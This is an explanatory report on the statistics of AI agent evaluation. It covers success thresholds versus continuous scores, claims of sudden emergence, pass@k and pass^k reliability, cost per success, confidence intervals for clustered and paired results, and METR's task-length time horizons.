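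Ranks are easy to understand and work for any kind of score, including one with no upper limit. But they depend on who else entered. Bronze goes to the top 40% of teams in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, but only to the top 10% when there are a thousand or more. Where many teams submitted nearly the same solution, a tiny improvement can raise an agent's rank by dozens of places. The human results also date from the original competition, so an agent may win a medal partly because it has newer software than the human teams had.

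### A convention

Early reinforcement-learning environments often came with a score at which researchers called them "solved". In CartPole, part of a toolkit that OpenAI released in 2016, a program balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. The original version capped each episode at 200 points, and researchers considered it solved once a program averaged at least 195 over 100 consecutive episodes. The threshold met no practical need, but because everyone used it, researchers could compare how quickly different methods reached it.

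This threshold applied to an average over 100 episodes, so it differed from a success rate. A program that scored 200 in 95 episodes but dropped the pole halfway through the other five would have averaged exactly 195 and solved CartPole, while one that scored 194 every time would not have.

Such conventions are still in use. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) collected published results from ten agent test suites to find out whether a subset of the tasks could predict an agent's full success rate. Where results were not already pass or fail, they counted a task as successful if its fractional score, or its success rate over repeated runs, was at least 50%. This treats the two measures alike, although completing half of a task is different from completing all of it in half of the runs. Under this rule, an agent that completed every task in exactly half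 of its runs would get a success rate of 100%.

The rule probably does little harm for the paper's own question, because the same rule applies to both the subset and the full suite. It would be a poor basis for deciding whether to use an agent, because nothing connects the 50% threshold with usable work.

### The needs of a use

A threshold is easiest to defend when it marks the point at which somebody would use the work. The experiment on METR's own repository had a scale of this kind. Maintainers graded each proposed change to the code as they would in an ordinary review:

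| Score | Maintainer's judgement |
|---|---|
| 0 | Wrong, and needs fundamental rework |
| 0.25 | Needs minor changes before it can go in |
| 0.75 | Has small flaws but can go in |
| 1 | Can go in as it is |

Here 0.75 is the obvious threshold, because it separates changes that the maintainers would accept from those they would send back. Any threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.75 gives the same success rate, because no score lies between those two values.

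Kwa and colleagues published average scores instead, which leave the success rate uncertain. On one issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.45 over five attempts. That average could come from three acceptable attempts with small flaws and two worthless ones, or from two perfect attempts, one that needed minor changes and two worthless ones. The share of acceptable attempts was therefore either 60% or 40%.

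A threshold based on use is hard to set because users have different needs. A maintainer with spare time might welcome a change that needs minor corrections, while a company that wants to merge changes without review might accept no score below 1. Someone who knows the use must also grade the work or write a checker to grade it, and the repository experiment covered only a handful of issues.

### When the threshold becomes the goal

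In one common training method, developers collect many runs, keep the successful ones and train the agent to imitate them. If the reward can take any value between 0 and 1, they first have to decide which runs count as successes. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what happens when they use a reward threshold to decide.

Russo's starting point is a way of labelling runs that preserves the original goal. A run with a reward of 0.7 gets the label "success" with probability 0.7. The average label then equals the average reward, so raising one raises the other. This is the same as drawing a random threshold for each run. A fixed threshold replaces the average reward with a different goal, the chance of clearing that threshold. Russo calls this a *proxy reward*, and compares the improvement in the original goal under the two kinds of label:

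improvement with the proxy / improvement with faithful labels = (spread with the proxy / spread with faithful labels) × correlation

The *spread* measures how much the chance of success differs between the available actions, relative to its average. The *correlation* measures how closely the proxy and the original reward match on which actions are better than usual. A threshold can help by separating good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, which raises the spread. It does harm if the wrong actions are more likely to meet it, because the correlation can then fall to zero or below.

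Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 options. One is good and steady, with an average reward of 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, with rewards mostly near 0 or near 1. The chances of exceeding various thresholds follow from the distributions that Russo specifies. The table uses a volatile option from the middle of Russo's range:

| Threshold | Steady option | Volatile option |
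|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 92% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all of the steady option's runs count as successes, so an agent that imitates successes moves strongly towards it. In Russo's example, moderately high thresholds improve the average reward much more than faithful labels do. At 0.99, the volatile option succeeds four times as often as the steady one, and imitating successes lowers the agent's average reward. The two options' curves have crossed, as they did for agents A and B.

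Russo's result is about training, but a developer who picks an agent by its success rate runs the same risk. If the 100 options were 100 agents and the threshold were 0.99, the steady agent would rank near the bottom. That would be right if a reward of 0.98 were useless, but a bad mistake if it were nearly as good as 1. Low thresholds can mislead too, because improving on a partial match that already passes doesn't raise an agent's success rate.

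### Why steady progress can look sudden

In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities were missing from small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. They called these abilities *emergent*. The reports caused concern because dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of measure causes most of these jumps. Their argument uses the same formula as the one for full marks. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If the answer to a sum has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about p⁵:

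| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

As p rises, the number of wrong tokens falls proportionally, while the share of correct answers stays low at first and then climbs steeply. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is untrue, but they found that the formula matched the general shape of the published results.

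Researchers tested whether the scoring method could explain sudden jumps in ability, using four models of the GPT-3 family that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. As models got larger, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when answers were scored as right or wrong, but it improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. Small tests also make the jump look sharper, because a model that answers 1% of questions correctly will score zero on a 50-question test about three times in five. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

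Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there depended on one of two measures. One gives credit only if the answer matches the stored text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. For the model family LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps disappeared under a measure based on the probability the model gave each option.

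With a fixed success threshold, an agent's success rate can change sharply even if its rewards shift smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about continuous scores in general. Suppose an agent's rewards form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.7. If the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the success rate rises from about 2% to 98%.

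The strongest counter-evidence comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared them by *loss* instead of by size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems), models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

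Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two continuous measures and still found the change at about 2.2, so the choice of measure can't explain every case. However, they did not repeat it for the maths problems, and one of the continuous measures was already improving before the change (they argue that this does not always mean better performance). Performance also rose gradually after the flat stretch rather than suddenly, although nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the flat stretch.

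*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at once during training. These statistics describe a model's language, so they have little bearing on whether success at tasks arrives suddenly. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that some jumps disappear under continuous measures and others remain. For some of the jumps that remain, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two distinct groups.

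A sudden rise in an agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent itself changed suddenly, especially when tasks have many steps and only a full score counts as success. But if users get no benefit from a half-finished task, an agent becomes useful to them when it goes from finishing 3% of tasks to finishing 95%, even if its abilities improved gradually. It is better to predict when that will happen with a continuous score and to confirm it with a success rate.

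### Reporting the threshold

Anyone who chooses a threshold after seeing the rewards of A and B can make either agent win, so testers should fix the threshold before they see the agents' scores and say how they chose it. HCAST's target scores existed before the human testers started work. The RE-Bench thresholds came later, but METR calculated them from human scores, which leaves less room to favour a particular agent.

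The success rate at a single threshold does not show most of the curve, and even two summary figures can leave much of it unknown. WebShop's two measures, average reward and success rate, give only the area under the curve and its height at c = 1. For the rule that buys the first search result, these were 45.6 out of 100 and 9.6%, so the rule's success rate at a threshold of 0.5 could be anything from about 10% to about 82%.

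Testers can avoid this by plotting the success rate at every threshold. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a test for learning programs, plotted the share of games in which a program reached each score or better. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) includes the same kind of plot for 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. If a plot takes too much space, testers can instead report success rates at several thresholds, as with MLE-bench's three medals.

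The success rates on the curve depend on whether it plots single runs or averages over runs. The 2024 paper averages each program's runs on a task before plotting. If agent B were scored this way over many runs, every task would average about 0.6. The curve would then show a success rate of 100% at a threshold of 0.5 and 0% at full marks, although B's actual rate is 50% at both. Agarwal and colleagues recommend plotting single runs because averaging first gives a biased picture of the scores when there are few runs. They also add a band around the curve to show its uncertainty.

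Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *optimality gap*, which may suit users better than an average or a success rate when they care about reaching a target and gain little from exceeding it. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of the target, with no credit for exceeding it. For a target of 0.7, agent A has a gap of 0 and agent B a gap of 0.25, because half of B's runs fall short by 0.5. Unlike a success rate, the gap distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. Somebody still has to choose the target, so Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the results of every run, which would let readers apply their own threshold.

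## Repeated attempts, reliability and sampling error

Agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in reliability, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If both attempt every task once, both score about 60%.

Repeated attempts tell them apart. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a particular task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

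pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The figure for a whole test suite is the average over its tasks. With eight attempts, the two agents look like this:

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

Any other agent with an average success rate of 60% falls between these two extremes, with a pass@8 between 60% and 99.9% and a pass^8 between 1.7% and 60%. The more its successes are concentrated in the same tasks, the closer both figures are to 60%.

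### Estimating both from a few runs

Nobody knows p, so testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer-service suite whose paper introduced pass^k, gives unbiased estimates for a single task:

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, there are ten ways to pick two of the five. Three of the ten pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.3 and the estimate of pass@2 is 0.9.

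Putting the observed success rate into the first pair of formulas makes agents look too consistent. Here, the observed rate of 3/5 would give 0.36 and 0.84 instead. For a task with a true success probability of 0.6, this method with five runs gives an average pass^2 of 0.41, although the correct value is 0.36.

A worse mistake is to estimate pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, by raising a whole suite's success rate to the power k. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%, but the model's pass^8 was about 25%. It was therefore inconsistent across attempts, and much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

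### Which measure suits which use

pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a success and throw the failures away. Software tests can pick out the one working program among eight attempts, so a developer who pays for eight attempts really does get the benefit of pass@8. Without such a check, the developer has eight programs and no idea which to use. The failures must also be harmless. An agent that books seven wrong flights and then the right one has succeeded at least once, but its customer now has eight bookings.

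pass^k suits work where every attempt counts. Yao and colleagues proposed it for customer service, where many people make the same request and all of them should get the right result. To test this, τ-bench repeats each task with a language model playing the customer, so the wording of the conversation changes while the request stays the same. (Some of its tasks have flaws of their own.)

However, pass^k only measures repeated attempts at the *same* task. If a company gives an agent eight different tasks picked at random, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.6^8, or 1.7%, for both the steady and the erratic agent. The steady agent is still more useful because the company can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else.

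How much consistency matters also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

Recent agents still often pass a task on one run and fail it on another. *E-Bench* (2026), a suite of multi-step tasks in real software products, ran each task three times and gave no partial credit. The best model, Kimi-K3, had an average success rate of 73.8%. It solved 87.6% of tasks in at least one run (pass@3) and 58.8% in all three runs (pass^3), so it had both successes and failures on about 29% of tasks. For GPT-5.5, that share was 25%.

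### Consistency in recent tests

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is the largest of these studies, but it provides less evidence about consistency than its title suggests. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three runs per task in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 episodes. The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person at most five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but hardly changed in document processing.

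Khanal and colleagues base their "reliability" ranking of models on the success rate on the longest tasks, not on pass^k. This ranking can differ from the one on short tasks. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B had similar success rates on the shortest tasks, at 74.7% and 75.8%, but on the longest they scored 54.5% and 34.3%.

They also report that, for the four strongest models, results vary more among long tasks than among short ones, while for most of the weaker models they vary less. They interpret high variance as a sign of capability. But most of this pattern follows from arithmetic, because the variance of pass/fail results is about p(1 − p), which is highest when the success rate p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 93.9% on the two shorter groups of tasks to 83.2% on the two longer ones. This multiplied p(1 − p) by 2.4, and the reported variance rose by a factor of 2.6. Llama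 3.1 8B's success rate fell from 18.2% to 4.9%, further from 50%, so its variance shrank.

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency directly. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two suites: a verified subset of τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and work with files. Where the models allowed it, they set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Results still varied from run to run, which they attribute to such causes as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, their score for the task is:

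outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs give the same result and falls towards 0 as the numbers of successes and failures become equal. It was modest for every model, and the newest models did not reliably improve on both suites. A broader reliability score, which also covers factors such as sensitivity to rephrased instructions, rose only slightly in two years, while success rates rose considerably.

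Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they can approach a task in more ways. This finding is harder to interpret because an agent that fails every run also has a consistency of 1, so some of the small models may have scored high by consistently failing. Using five runs per task also inflates the scores of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average.

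Even the best models of late 2026 score lower when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, in 136 families of four close variants. These are single questions answered without tools, so they test models rather than agents. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try. A stricter measure counts a family as solved only if the model answers all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in all. By this measure, the same five models solved 85.8% of the families on average.

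Repetition accounts for little of that drop. For these five models, the average is 96.9% on one try and 95.5% when all four tries at one question must be right. Most of the fall to 85.8% comes from having to answer four different questions, just as full marks are harder to earn on a task with more requirements. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all its errors were on questions it always got wrong, as with the steady agent. Weaker models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it sometimes did.

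The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 85.8% is not a rate for everyday use. It also has no human equivalent, because Kelly and colleagues didn't give people the variants. Individual people, working without a calculator, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If they did equally well on each variant and their errors were independent, they would get all four right only 68% of the time, even with one try at each.

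### Agreement without success

An agent that always fails can look perfectly consistent. Consistency can also mislead in tests of how agents recover from mistakes. In these tests, researchers save an agent's state after something has gone wrong. From that point they try several recovery actions, such as retrying the step or handing it to another agent, and run each one several times to see which does best. If the same action keeps doing best in independent batches of runs, the result looks trustworthy.

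*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) proves that such agreement cannot reveal how often the winner succeeds. Suppose two equally costly actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. In a single round, the first wins alone with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the second wins alone with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and otherwise they tie. If the success probabilities are instead 0.2 and 0.1, the first wins alone with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, as before.

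The match holds for any number of rounds. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be 1 if the first or second action succeeds in a round and 0 if it fails. Replace Y₁ with 1 − Y₂, and Y₂ with 1 − Y₁. This turns success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 into 0.2 and 0.1, but the first action's lead does not change:

(1 − Y₂) − (1 − Y₁) = Y₁ − Y₂

A record of which action is ahead therefore looks the same in both cases, however long it is. The remedy is to report the average success rate of the two actions as well, which is 0.85 in one case and 0.15 in the other. (The outcome consistency score has the same symmetry, giving 0.64 for a success rate of 90% and also for 10%, but Rabanser and colleagues report success rates alongside it.)

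Repeated tests can agree on the best action without finding one that works. Xu and colleagues tested three recovery actions on 12 saved failures with three models. With one run per action, independent batches for the model GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best action 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of fresh runs. Every agreement was a tie in which all three actions had failed in both batches. Choosing models and actions by agreement led to success in 1.3% of fresh runs, compared with 6.5% when choosing them by average result. More than half of the 864 episodes failed because the model did not follow the test's protocol, so the low success rates may be a poor measure of recovery itself, but they still show that shared failure can produce agreement.

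### The cost of one success

A low success rate may not matter much to someone who can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes a measure for this case:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

The expected cost of a success is the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If runs cost 1 dollar each and 1% of them succeed, a success costs 100 dollars on average. In one of Irregular's own tests, which involved a misused encryption scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at 3.81 dollars a run, so the expected cost was 224 dollars. In another, which required the model to move through a network and exploit a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs and the expected cost was 965 dollars, an amount many criminals could afford.

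The measure suits attackers who can try many targets, lose little when an attempt fails and need only an occasional success. It suits a spy much less, because a single failed attempt might alert the target, so the chance of success on the first few attempts matters more than the cost.

The expected cost is only an average. If an agent succeeds in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 runs all fail, and it takes about 300 runs to be 95% sure of a success. The estimate is also very uncertain when successes are rare. One success in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate between 0.03% and 5.4%, so at 1 dollar a run, the cost per success could be from about 18 to 4,000 dollars. Even if all 100 runs fail, the true rate could still be 3%. Irregular therefore recommends that testers who report a task as unsolved also report how much they spent on it, since giving up after 2 dollars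 is much weaker evidence than giving up after 10,000.

The calculation also has to be made separately for each task. If an agent averages 1% because it always solves one task in 100 and never solves the others, no amount of money spent on more attempts will solve the other 99.

Cost also affects comparisons between agents, because retries can raise an agent's score without making it more capable. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) found that simple methods, such as calling a model several times, did better than complicated agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and cost much less. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports cost next to accuracy for 21,730 runs. On one suite of scientific tasks, GPT-5 and the smaller o4-mini both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

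### The margin of error

All these figures come from a limited number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks and asks how far the score might be from the agent's average over that larger set. The usual measure is the *standard error*. For a success rate s on n independent tasks, each run once, it is:

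standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the success rate s. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, and the interval runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many tasks, and narrowing it to 3 percentage points on either side requires about 1,000 tasks.

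For an average reward with partial credit, s(1 − s) overstates the uncertainty, and testers should use the variance of the rewards instead. The formula also gives a misleading standard error of zero when the success rate is 0% or 100%. Most of the models tested by Kelly and colleagues got at least one answer right in all 136 families, a rate of 100%. The researchers used the Wilson interval instead, which gives these models a range from 97.3% to 100%.

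Small differences in rank are often well within the margin of error. Khanal and colleagues describe the model GLM-4.5 Air as first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. But it came first by only one task out of 99, with a margin of error of 4 points either side, and another table in the paper places it fourth on the shortest tasks too. Its fall in rank is therefore not well supported, although its fall in success rate on long tasks is.

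### Repeated runs and related tasks

Running the same 100 tasks eight times produces 800 episodes. Using n = 800 in the formula reduces the standard error from 4.9 points to 1.7. This is correct for the erratic agent, because chance on each attempt is the only source of variation. But 1.7 is far too low for the steady agent, whose standard error is still 4.9 points because its seven extra runs repeat the results of the first.

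With K runs per task, the variance of the average score, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + variance within a task / K) / number of tasks

Running each task more times reduces only the variance that comes from differences between runs of the same task. In Miller's example, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Four runs per task halve the variance of the average score compared with one run, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Any further reduction requires more tasks. The safe procedure is to average the runs of each task first and then calculate the standard error from those averages, with n as the number of tasks.

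Lowering the temperature to zero to reduce noise changes the model being tested. In one of Miller's examples, on true-or-false questions, it raises the average score from 67% to 75% and makes the results vary more from question to question. Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that setting.

Different tasks can also be too similar to count as independent, for instance when several use the same website or are variants of one problem. If families contain m tasks each, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, then approximately:

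clustered standard error = standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 100 tasks come in 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family. The standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.5 points, and the interval around 60% runs from about 43% to 77%. Miller gives a more general formula for families of any size and applies it to results from Anthropic's models. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one, so the questions were as informative as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, the two standard errors differed by only 10%.

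Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing from the same year, which found that typical standard errors for language models are 40 to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

### The bootstrap

Measures such as pass^k over a family of questions have no simple formula for the standard error, so testers can use the *bootstrap* instead. A program draws 100 tasks at random from a suite of 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score for this new set, then repeats this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

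The bootstrap has to draw whole units, so if tasks come in families, it should draw entire families with all their runs, as Kelly and colleagues did. Drawing single runs would repeat the mistake of treating 800 runs as 800 tasks. METR draws task families, then tasks, then runs to calculate the intervals for its time horizons. For a plain average over many independent tasks, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary, since the formula gives the same answer. The bootstrap also can't help when every result is a success, because every new set then scores 100% too.

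### Comparing two agents

The same model can differ from itself in two runs of a test by more than the published gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for calculating such intervals, points out. A gap therefore needs its own margin of error. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, once each:

| | Second agent succeeds | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent succeeds | 58 | 2 |
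| First agent fails | 10 | 30 |

The first agent scores 60% and the second 68%. If the two scores came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 6.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for the second agent's lead would run from −5 to 21 points, so it might not be ahead.

But the agents attempted the same 100 tasks and got the same result on 88 of them. A *paired comparison* subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error of those differences. Here the standard error is 3.4 points and the interval for the difference in success rates is about 1 to 15 points, so the second agent is probably better. Pairing makes the estimate more precise whenever the agents tend to fail on the same tasks, which is usual. Readers can use this method only if the testers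 publish results for each task, because the two success rates do not show how often the agents got the same result.

Paired comparisons still need many tasks to detect small differences. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With 198 questions, each answered once by each model, the smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting is 13 points. Ten answers per question reduce that to 7.5 points.

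Comparing many models on a leaderboard raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Six models form 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, testing each pair with a 5% risk of a false alarm would produce at least one false difference 54% of the time. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are reliable only if the analysis pairs the models' results on each question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

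### What counts equally

Running some tasks more often than others can change how much each task counts in an average. If testers run an easy task ten times and a hard one twice, and the agent always solves the easy task and never the hard one, pooling the episodes gives a success rate of 83%. Calculating a success rate for each task and then averaging the two rates gives 50%.

Evaluators must also choose whether to weight tasks equally or to weight families of similar tasks equally. Suppose a suite has 50 variants of one task and ten unrelated tasks, and an agent solves all the variants and half of the others. Its success rate is 92% if every task counts equally and 55% if every family does. Weighting families equally keeps the variants from dominating the score, but each unrelated task then counts as much as all 50 variants together, so one lucky run on an unrelated task can raise the score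 by 9 points. Equal weight per task makes sense if the variants are common in real use, while equal weight per family makes sense if there are many variants only because they were easy to write.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, every family has four questions, so weighting by question or by family gives the same average score. The four kinds of question are less balanced, with 51 families about images and only 18 about reasoning and language. On the strictest measure, GPT-6.1 Terra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 76.4% to 73.7%. If the four kinds counted equally, the lead would shrink from 2.7 points to 0.2.

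Missing episodes can change how much each task counts toward an average. In a trial run for the study by Khanal and colleagues, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones. Their averages therefore came mostly from easy tasks, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15%. The researchers replaced these models in the full study and recommend that testers report what share of the planned episodes ran to the end.

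## Time horizons: task length at a fixed success rate

A success rate depends as much on the tasks as on the agent. An agent that scores 70% on one suite may score 20% on a harder one, and once agents solve nearly everything in a suite, its scores are no longer useful for comparing them. METR tries to express ability in a unit people already understand, by measuring the length of a task as the time a skilled human needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds.

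### From passes and failures to a length

METR's tasks vary enormously in length. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. The method that Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025 has four steps:

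1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. If there are no usable times, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.
2. The agent attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR has since described using six.
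3. Each run becomes a pass or a fail, using the human-based thresholds described earlier where the task has a continuous score.
4. A program fits a logistic curve, which is a smooth S-shape, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.

The curve has the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The odds of success are (h / t)^β, so with a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

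The program chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. Sixteen variants of one task, for example, count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

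horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 2.1 hours. The whole curve for this agent looks like this:

| Length of task for a skilled human | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% |
| 15 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2.1 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 71% |
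| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 32% |

### What a 12-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its estimates, explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is for people. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work by itself for 12 hours, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits into independent pieces.

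The 50% is also ambiguous, because the agent might always solve half of the tasks of that length, like the steady agent in the previous section, or have an even chance on each one, like the erratic agent. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was in between. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and got mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have helped on only some of the tasks it failed.

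Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across the suite when they reanalyzed METR's data for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were unanimous (all passes or all failures), compared with the 60% or so expected if task length were all that mattered and runs were independent.

The human in the definition is skilled but new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. In the experiment on METR's own code repository, contractors were much slower than the maintainers, and the agents performed as the contractors' times predicted but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes, so a company comparing an agent with its own experienced staff should expect a much shorter horizon.

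A time horizon also makes sense only where the time a task takes humans predicts an agent's success. It did in the 2025 suite, where the logarithm of that time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the average success rate. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships in METR's own attempt with video-understanding tasks and in a 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant work. If two-hour tasks are no harder for an agent than ten-minute ones, an increase in its horizon from ten minutes to two hours is nearly meaningless.

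### The choice of 50% or 80%

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1 in the formula above. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore had an 80% horizon of only 20 to 30 minutes. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, with 80% horizons doubling every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207.

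Many uses need a success rate above 80%. The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, and for the agent in the table the 99% horizon is a little over two minutes. But METR doesn't publish such figures. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a single broken task could distort the result.

Even the 80% horizon depends partly on how an agent does at tasks it usually fails, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limits that an agent that improves at those harder tasks can have a *lower* 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve. METR called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check".

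### How much the analysis matters

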